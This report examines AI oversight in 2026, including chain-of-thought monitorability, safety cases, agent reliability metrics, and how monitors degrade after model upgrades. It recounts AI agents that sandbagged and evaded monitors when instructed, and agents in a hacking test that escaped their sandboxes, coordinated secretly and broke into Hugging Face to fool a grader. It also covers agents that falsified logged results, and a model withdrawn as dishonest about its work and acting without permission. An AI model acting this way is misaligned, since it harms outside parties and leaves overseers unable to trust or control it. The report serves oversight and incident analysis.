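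Two tests of whether Astra attacks systems it has no permission to touch produced very different results. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra extremely hard hacking problems and placed an easier, forbidden target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. The UK's AI Security Institute, using its own simulated hacking tasks, found that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access. In late September, the institute reported that Astra attacked outside targets more often than earlier OpenAI models.

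The institute's result is also hard to interpret, because Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated and may have thought the attack harmless. But the contrast shows that a score of zero in one situation proves little about others. OpenAI added a warning about this to the system card six days after release.

### Reading the chain of thought

Chain-of-thought monitoring can show developers why a model acted as it did, which helps them learn more from a test or from ordinary use. It helps a weak overseer because a stated intention is much easier to recognise than a well-disguised flaw. An engineer might never find a faulty security check in two thousand lines of code, but would understand a remark in the model's reasoning that a real check was too difficult to write and a fake one would pass the tests.

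The method depends on the model having to write down its reasoning to do hard tasks, and on that reasoning fairly describing what it is doing. Both conditions held less well for Astra than they had before.

UK AISI measured how well models solve mathematics problems without writing any reasoning first. GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 3.6 minutes and Astra, released about eight weeks apart from it, had one of 30.9 minutes, more than three doublings higher. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at 15 to 40 minutes on a broader set of tasks. Before Astra, its research team's median forecast was 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

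Astra was therefore about three years early on an ability that directly affects oversight, though it showed no jump on the general index that month. The 4.8-fold margin calculated above for quarterly tests would not have covered an 8.6-fold rise. The exact size of the rise is uncertain, because Astra may have seen some of UK AISI's problems in training and was close to the maximum score on the other set.

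OpenAI also tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. At comparable reasoning lengths, Astra did so 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to make it misleading. Astra's reasoning was also often shorter, and left out evidence a monitor would need.

OpenAI concluded that monitoring had become substantially less reliable, even when nobody encouraged Astra to evade it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. They also had it sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities, and concluded that if it tried this covertly "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A model that sandbags can appear to be below a capability threshold it has already crossed.

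Other findings were more reassuring. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so its reasoning should remain visible on tasks that require writing much of it out. Monitors were much better at detecting sabotage when they had access to Astra's actions as well as its reasoning. These results support monitoring both, but a supervisor that depends on actions must again judge work it may not understand.

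The cause of the decline is still unclear. One known danger is letting the program that grades a model's work see the model's reasoning, because training can then teach the model to write reasoning the grader likes. OpenAI accidentally did this in some training of earlier models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant grading of this kind took place for Astra. During reinforcement learning, the model became better at controlling its reasoning and at doing without it. If ordinary capability training causes the decline, avoiding the grading mistake won't stop it.

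Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already warned of this weakness in a 2025 paper he co-wrote, which called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. By the time of Astra's release he was warning of an "unchecked alien intelligence", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI accepts that it needs ways to check alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning. Candidates include detectors that read the model's internal activity.

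OpenAI also promised not to accept a further decline past some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment holds in unfamiliar situations. This promise will restrain the company only if it sets the limit before seeing the next model's score.

### What developers did in 2026

Developers often had to decide with evidence this incomplete, and several times they held something back.

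| When | What the developer held back | What ended the hold |
|---|---|---|
| By July 20 | OpenAI: internal access to a long-running model | New tests and monitoring, then limited access |
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | The main pause lasted two weeks; the largest run restarted on August 28 |
| August | Anthropic: its riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Work stopped for several weeks |
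| September 3 | OpenAI: Astra's most advanced hacking abilities | A few testers had access first, with wider access for defenders planned |
| Late September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI made resumption conditional on better safeguards |
| September 28 | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the release |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, in the July case, limited use by staff revealed failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. The company then built new tests from those failures. This supports releasing models in stages, because a developer that lets nobody use a model won't learn about such problems. Staff use is safe, though, only if the company can recover from the first serious failure.

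The August pauses followed the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company used the time to isolate its research systems more strictly, test them against simulated attacks and extend its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a two-week delay postpones growth of about 8%. That is little growth to postpone in order to close known security gaps, but two weeks would not be enough to develop a new oversight method.

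Anthropic's August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes its own pause, which also covered external cyber evaluations. In February 2026, Semafor had reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The August pause shows that a company can stop work without an unconditional pledge, but outsiders can no longer count on Anthropic to do so.

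OpenAI released Astra even though monitoring had become less reliable. It argued that Astra was better aligned than Sol, so monitoring had less to catch. It also monitored Astra's use of tools after release and trained the model to resist misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test set of attempts to extract forbidden hacking help, while Sol refused 59%.

The limits on access are the strongest part of this case because they reduce the number of people who can use the most dangerous abilities, whatever Astra's own aims are. The argument from alignment is weaker because some of its evidence comes from tests that Astra often recognised as tests, and some from a monitor reading Astra's reasoning, which OpenAI had found less informative. Losing the ability to check a model is a reason to demand more evidence that it is aligned, but most of OpenAI's evidence was of the kinds that this loss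 had weakened.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of tests stopping a release. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. The decision to withhold the model was separate from the late-September training pause, which followed an agent's unauthorised query to a public chatbot.

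The tests gave OpenAI a bad result, which is more informative than a good one, and Astra provided a recent model for comparison. OpenAI won't always have these advantages. If GPT-6.1 had been better at recognising tests, it might have scored well despite having the same faults.

OpenAI hopes to build later GPT-6 models by giving the same base model more reinforcement learning. Repeated retraining and testing gives deceptive models more chances to pass. If each deceptive candidate has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes is 41%. Developers can limit this risk by keeping some tests out of the training process entirely. For Astra, OpenAI did this by building several alignment tests after training had finished.

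### Requiring an argument before training continues

In all these cases, the developer had to be persuaded to stop. With a safety case, the developer has to argue that it is safe to proceed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

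A safety case for a training run might work like this.

1. The developer states the main claim, for example that continuing the run will not cause serious harm outside the company.
2. It divides this into smaller claims. The model cannot reach the internet, a monitor would notice an attempt, and staff would stop the run in time.
3. It gives evidence for each, such as the results of simulated break-outs and practice alarms.
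4. It states the assumptions and the conditions under which the argument no longer holds.
5. Someone with the authority to stop the run looks for weaknesses and decides whether the argument is good enough.

The fourth step matters most for a capability jump. Evidence that a container holds one model is weak evidence that it will hold another that is much better at hacking. The case should therefore expire when the model passes a stated level of ability, or when monitors begin to miss more than a stated share of planted misbehaviour. Without such conditions, a developer could keep relying on an argument written for a weaker model.

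On September 28, the day the shelving of GPT-6.1 became public, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unfamiliar behaviour.

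By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was training frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment. This check improves as the models do, provided they really try. OpenAI's internal safety group may review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Outside review would be more valuable, since the company writes the safety case and profits if it is accepted.

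Outside evaluators can't always publish their findings freely either. METR (2026) disclosed that it had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could write common requirements for safety cases, but the industry would be checking itself.

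### The dispute over slowing down

The case for slowing down is that capability can rise faster than developers produce convincing evidence of safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Pachocki's warning that month about scaling at full speed also supports slowing down, as does Christiano's estimate of the takeover risk, which assumed that companies would not slow down or take extra care.

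Competition is the most serious objection. If a company is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six, it ends up four months behind. The rival then has the most capable model and may have weaker safeguards. A company acting alone can therefore stop for about as long as its lead lasts without falling behind. That was enough time for the August security work, but not for research that might take a year. thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond to the shelving of GPT-6.1 by holding back its own next large models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. By November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models.

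According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry doesn't need to slow down, and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that individual companies can sometimes hold back a model they know is faulty, but it doesn't cover faults their tests miss or a company that thinks it can't wait.

The Trump administration objects to a slowdown on national grounds. In late September, the Associated Press reported that Donald Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and CBS News reported that he had said the country would not be "putting on brakes". That same week, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so any slowdown in the United States depends for now on the companies' choices. OpenAI says it will slow or stop systems it cannot sufficiently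 safeguard, but the company itself judges what is sufficient.

OpenAI's latest proposal is meant to address the competition problem. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from December 1, the company wants developers to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The first check would be on how well people can monitor the model, which is the right place to start because much of the other evidence depends on it.

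The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be and how a developer would pass the check. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure closely related to pre-training loss, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a limit. Developers can forecast perplexity, so they would know roughly when the check was due. But perplexity would probably miss much of what reinforcement learning adds. Astra's hacking and its ability to reason without writing matter more to an overseer than its skill at predicting text, and both could jump while perplexity followed its usual trend.

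## Supervising autonomous systems in use

A new model can beat the old one on every test and still make a company's work less reliable, because the company will give it more tasks and check a smaller share of them. Suppose the old model fails at 5% of its tasks. The company gives it 200 tasks a day, and employees check them all. The new model fails at only 2%, so the company gives it 2,000 tasks a day and employees check one in ten. Failures rise from 10 a day to 40, and nobody checks 36 of them.

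Companies also tend to give a more capable model longer tasks and access to more accounts and tools. Early mistakes then have more time to spread, and any mistake can do more damage. The people and monitors watching the new model are still prepared for the old one's failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites agents that seemed capable in internal tests and then failed in use. The software company Replit's assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation.

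### Average success and reliability

Two agents with the same average success rate of 80% can differ in how predictably they fail. One might always succeed at the same 80% of tasks and always fail at the rest, so its operator can learn which tasks not to give it. The other might have an 80% chance of success at every task, so succeeding at a task today doesn't mean it will succeed at the same task tomorrow.

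Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton, therefore measure consistency by running each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, a task's score is

consistency = (2*p* − 1)².

They then average this over all the tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36.

Robustness is how much of its success rate an agent keeps when conditions change, for example when someone rewords the instructions or a tool stops responding. Predictability concerns the agent's confidence in its own work. An agent that reports 80% confidence every time and succeeds 80% of the time is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which fifth of the work to check. The agent's confidence is useful for that only if it is higher for successes than for failures, a property the researchers call discrimination.

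Safety, in the narrow sense used here, combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity).

Rabanser and colleagues' safety score counts a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%, though few operators would consider them equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster, but the safety score is also an average and has the same problem.

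The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web research and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

| Measure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task under the same conditions | Low for every model, with little improvement |
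| Robustness | Reworded instructions, new data formats and simulated tool failures | Most models handled failures and new formats well, but many did worse with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | The agent rated its confidence after each task | Better calibration in recent models; discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | A language model looked for broken rules in the τ-bench runs | Fewer violations by recent models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

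Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than the overall reliability score, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs vary more. The consistency formula may also contribute, because a small model that fails a task every time scores a perfect 1. But a model that succeeds at every task at least 95% of the time must score at least 0.81. Capability and consistency are therefore less independent than the paper implies, and a large enough improvement in accuracy would also raise consistency.

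The study covers two benchmarks, with one harness for each. Its newest models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not GPT-6 Astra. The study is good evidence that an operator can't infer reliability from accuracy, but it doesn't show how reliable the latest models are.

Rare, serious failures are especially hard to measure with tests of this size. If an agent has no serious failures in *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs, so an agent with no serious failures in the test could still fail seriously in about 2.3% of runs. For comparison, the paper cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

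### Succeeding half the time and four times in five

METR's headline time horizons are the task lengths at which models succeed 50% of the time, a rate too low for most unsupervised work. On METR's older task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortened the horizon about elevenfold for Opus 4.5 and at least fivefold for Mythos Preview.

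A company that starts giving Mythos two-day projects because of the "16 hours" figure should expect about half of them to fail, even if they resemble METR's tasks. It should still expect one in five three-hour tasks to fail.

The horizon shrinks further as the required success rate rises. If the curve through Opus 4.5's two figures held at higher success rates, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That number shouldn't be taken literally, since METR's tasks can't measure success rates that high, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work in which one failure in a hundred is too many.

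The 80% horizon is also an average. A model with an 80% success rate might fail the same fifth of tasks every time or fail unpredictably at any of them, like the two agents above. An operator has to repeat each task to find out which is true.

### What a monitor misses after an upgrade

Some failures will get past any test, so operators also monitor agents while they work. Suppose an agent system takes a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. The monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. The operator then installs a more capable model. The number of actions quadruples, the share that is harmful stays the same, and the monitor detects only 70% of harmful actions because the new model's failures look different.

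| Per day | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Harmful actions | 10 | 40 |
| Harmful actions detected | 9 | 28 |
| Harmful actions missed | 1 | 12 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 4,000 |

The operator would have trouble noticing that anything had gone wrong. The share of actions that trigger an alert stays at about 0.1%, because nearly all alerts are false alarms. Confirmed harmful actions fall from 9 per million to 7, so the new model would look safer. The operator can find the real detection rate only by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches. With 100 planted actions, a drop in the detection rate from 90% to 70% would be easy to see.

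At five minutes each, 1,009 alerts take 84 hours to review, which is a full working day for ten or eleven people. After the upgrade, reviewing the alerts takes 42 people. If the team stays the same size and reviews alerts in random order, it gets through a quarter of them and finds about 7 of the 28 harmful actions that the monitor caught. Harmful actions that nobody stops then rise from 1 to 33 a day.

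A second AI model could screen the alerts first. Suppose it throws out 90% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the genuine alerts. About 425 alerts remain, which is less than half the team's old workload, and 25 of them are genuine. The system then misses 15 harmful actions a day rather than 33. This result depends on the second model recognising the genuine failures that the first has flagged, and it may reject the ones that look most unfamiliar.

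### How much people can review

Companies already let some work bypass human reviewers when the volume rises. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied a company of 802 developers that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level as AI came to write about 90% of them. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

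The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The total number of changes also tripled, so roughly nine times as many went through without human review. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting more changes bypass its human reviewers, who did not get faster.

People looked carefully at some of the AI's work. After the company set its target, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval. These comparisons adjust for the author, the month and the size of the change. But careful review of some changes does not catch problems in changes that no person opens.

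Human review has also declined in open-source projects among the developers who use AI most heavily. Bodkin and colleagues found that changes from "fleet operators", people who run many agents, received a formal human review less than 30% of the time, down from about 50% in early 2024. Across all contributors, review rates for AI-written and other changes differed by only about 8 percentage points. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it.

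Hiring more reviewers would help with the volume, but people are also bad at watching for something that rarely happens. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can worsen the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains that full automation leaves a person with two jobs, monitoring a system designed not to fail and taking over when it does. People pay poor attention during long monitoring, and they struggle when they suddenly have to take over in a difficult situation. Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that these problems remained.

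In the monitoring example, a reviewer sees about 111 false alarms for every genuine alert before the upgrade and 143 after it. Most reviewers would eventually start dismissing alerts out of habit. A model that causes fewer failures makes this worse, because reviewers get less practice at recognising failures.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it describes as comparable in scale. In ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions told agents to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that they would fail if they used any other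 route. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the internet and from other agents.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents given these tasks looked for another way to pass, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a software store shared by all the sandboxes. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

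OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them joined the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face. The research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

The agents hoped that Hugging Face's private data would show how ExploitGym's scoring program worked. They could already work out the flags, but they expected the program to check whether they had used the intended vulnerability, and they wanted to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined in anyway to help the other agents and because they expected any way of cheating they found to be widely useful.

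Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the server processes that handle its datasets. Less than 13 hours after getting into the first worker, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before then.

| Date | What happened |
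|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents getting forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After agents had overloaded the shared store, responders found that agents also had administrator control of it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests with a rebuilt store |
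| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 19 | A new alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI's monitoring did nothing to end the attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent but did not know who was responsible. The July 19 alert was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Responders linked it to the Hugging Face attack the next day, when they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents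 had stored outside the company.

OpenAI took five and a half hours after the alert to start shutting down the test. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys for OpenAI's security tools, and gained control of more of its machines. OpenAI blocked new runs by July 20 and reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down by July 23. It found and stopped one more version on July 29.

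Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI's own report. METR did not investigate the company's safeguards or response, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. But the account is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more credible. Axios concluded from it that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

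Even investigating the agents' actions afterwards required weak supervision. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and only six days at OpenAI's offices. They delegated most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, using about $400,000 in free model credits. The copies missed data, invented differences between datasets and often accepted the attacking agents' point of view. One copy's description of an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face repository did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the copies were lying, but doubts that it would have noticed.

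The records were not fully reliable either. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had replaced the real result of an action with a false one, always in small tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI was referring only to attempts during training.

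### A jump, poor containment or slow review

A capability jump may have contributed to the Hugging Face attack, but nobody has shown that one did. The agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities, and together they achieved things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. OpenAI had built its sandboxes for less capable attackers. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the research model's attempts to get round restrictions had increased over the course of its training, while serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during the same run. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to examine whether such behaviour emerged suddenly. METR's own investigation could not determine this because it did not cover the agents' training.

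The evidence for poor containment is much stronger. OpenAI had cut off direct internet access but let separate agents share one software store, and at first they all used the same password. The store could reach the internet, so an agent that took control of it could too.

OpenAI's review failed because of poor judgement as well as delay. On June 27, responders quickly traced the suspicious activity to the right test, understood that agents were using the store as a message board, and let the run continue. After July 5, they fixed the vulnerability the agents had used. But the incident response leaders did not realise how significant the message board was, so the tests resumed with models that had already learned to look for another way out. Stopping the tests on June 27 until someone understood this behaviour would probably have prevented the July attack, whether or not capability had jumped.

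OpenAI has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning, and argues that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though OpenAI already knew what to look for when it tested the monitoring. The security team would also have had to act on the alert, and staff did not act on one in June.

In the other well-documented case, at Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the intrusion was much less impressive and the delay much longer. On June 18, during another internal test, an OpenAI agent was looking for information about public spending on medicine when the portal blocked some of its requests. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent got around the blocks and reached files that were not public. These contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the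 agent had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August, six to eleven weeks after it happened, in the review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack. It did not tell the agency responsible until September 10, 84 days after the intrusion. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts".

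OpenAI emailed the notice to a public mailbox. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the mailbox once a day and that the agency took another five days to notify Australia's cyber security centre. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later described emails and texts showing further delays within the government.

Nothing about this case suggests a capability jump. The portal was an old system holding data that the government did not consider sensitive. Containment was poor because OpenAI gave an agent live internet access without ensuring that it would stop when a website refused a request. The most serious failure was the slow review. OpenAI had a record of the agent's actions all along, but found the intrusion only after a larger incident prompted it to check.

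### Upgrading a model in use

Both incidents took place in internal tests, not during ordinary upgrades, and in the Hugging Face case the safeguards were weaker than those customers' systems normally have. They still provide useful evidence for a company about to replace the model in a working system. A sensible procedure has five steps.

1. Repeat the reliability tests with the new model.
2. Start it with narrow permissions.
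3. Widen them only when the evidence supports it.
4. Keep the old model available.
5. Measure how long it takes to detect a harmful action and stop the agent.

The main reason to repeat the tests is the Princeton finding that a more accurate model can be no more consistent. The operator should run its own tasks several times each, in the harness it uses, then repeat them with reworded instructions and broken tools. It should also compare the models task by task. If the old model passes 90 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 95, the new model may still fail some tasks that employees have stopped checking. The tests should include a few impossible tasks, where the correct response is to report failure, because such tasks led the ExploitGym agents to look for ways out.

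Narrow permissions limit the damage from failures that the tests miss. An agent that can only read one folder can't delete a database, however badly it misunderstands its instructions. The operator also has to consider what the agent can reach indirectly, as the shared software store showed. After the incident, OpenAI barred its riskiest research work from reaching the internet, even through other services. But a tightly restricted agent is less useful, and employees may be tempted to give it a password to get something done.

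The new model would typically start by reading information, then propose actions for a person to approve, then take actions that are easy to undo, and finally take irreversible ones. Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work, with stricter requirements as it gains autonomy. They point out that an agent that fails unpredictably at one task in ten may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. The operator should set these requirements before seeing the new model's results.

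The evidence needed at each stage depends on how much harm a failure could do. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 approved actions without a serious failure support a failure rate below 1%, which may be enough for drafting emails. If even one harmful action in 100,000 would be too many, the operator needs about 300,000 checked actions with no failures. If a monitor does the checking and catches only 70% of harmful actions, the number rises to about 430,000. Even millions of logged actions are weak evidence of safety if nobody knows what share of harmful actions the monitor misses.

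Keeping the old model available has the least direct evidence, since nobody seems to have compared companies that do this with companies that don't. The rationale is that people hesitate to stop a system when stopping it also stops their work. If the old model can take over within minutes, a responder who is unsure about an alert has less reason to let the new model continue. The operator can also give both models the same tasks and investigate where their results differ.

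Switching back to the old model doesn't undo what the new one has already done. On July 19, agents running a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's shared store and used them to regain administrator access. A company that switches back should therefore replace passwords and check the files, accounts and messages that the new model created. It should also keep a few employees in practice at doing the work without AI, because the old model may be no better at handling the situation that caused the problem.

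Response time matters more after an upgrade because a more capable agent can do more damage in the same time. The operator can measure response time with unannounced drills in which a test agent takes a harmless but forbidden action. Each drill should record whether the monitor detected the action, when a person saw the alert, and when the agent stopped. Running the same drill with the old and new models would show whether the upgrade had made the monitor less effective.

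OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something concerning. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, it expects them to pause the work. If OpenAI had met these targets on July 19, it would have paused the agents about four and a half hours sooner. The rule also means that staff pause the work when they are unsure about a severe alert. This matters at least as much as speed, because on June 27 the on-call staff saw the warning and left the agents running. If false alarms are common, the rule will often interrupt work unnecessarily, so operators need to count unnecessary pauses as well as failures to pause.
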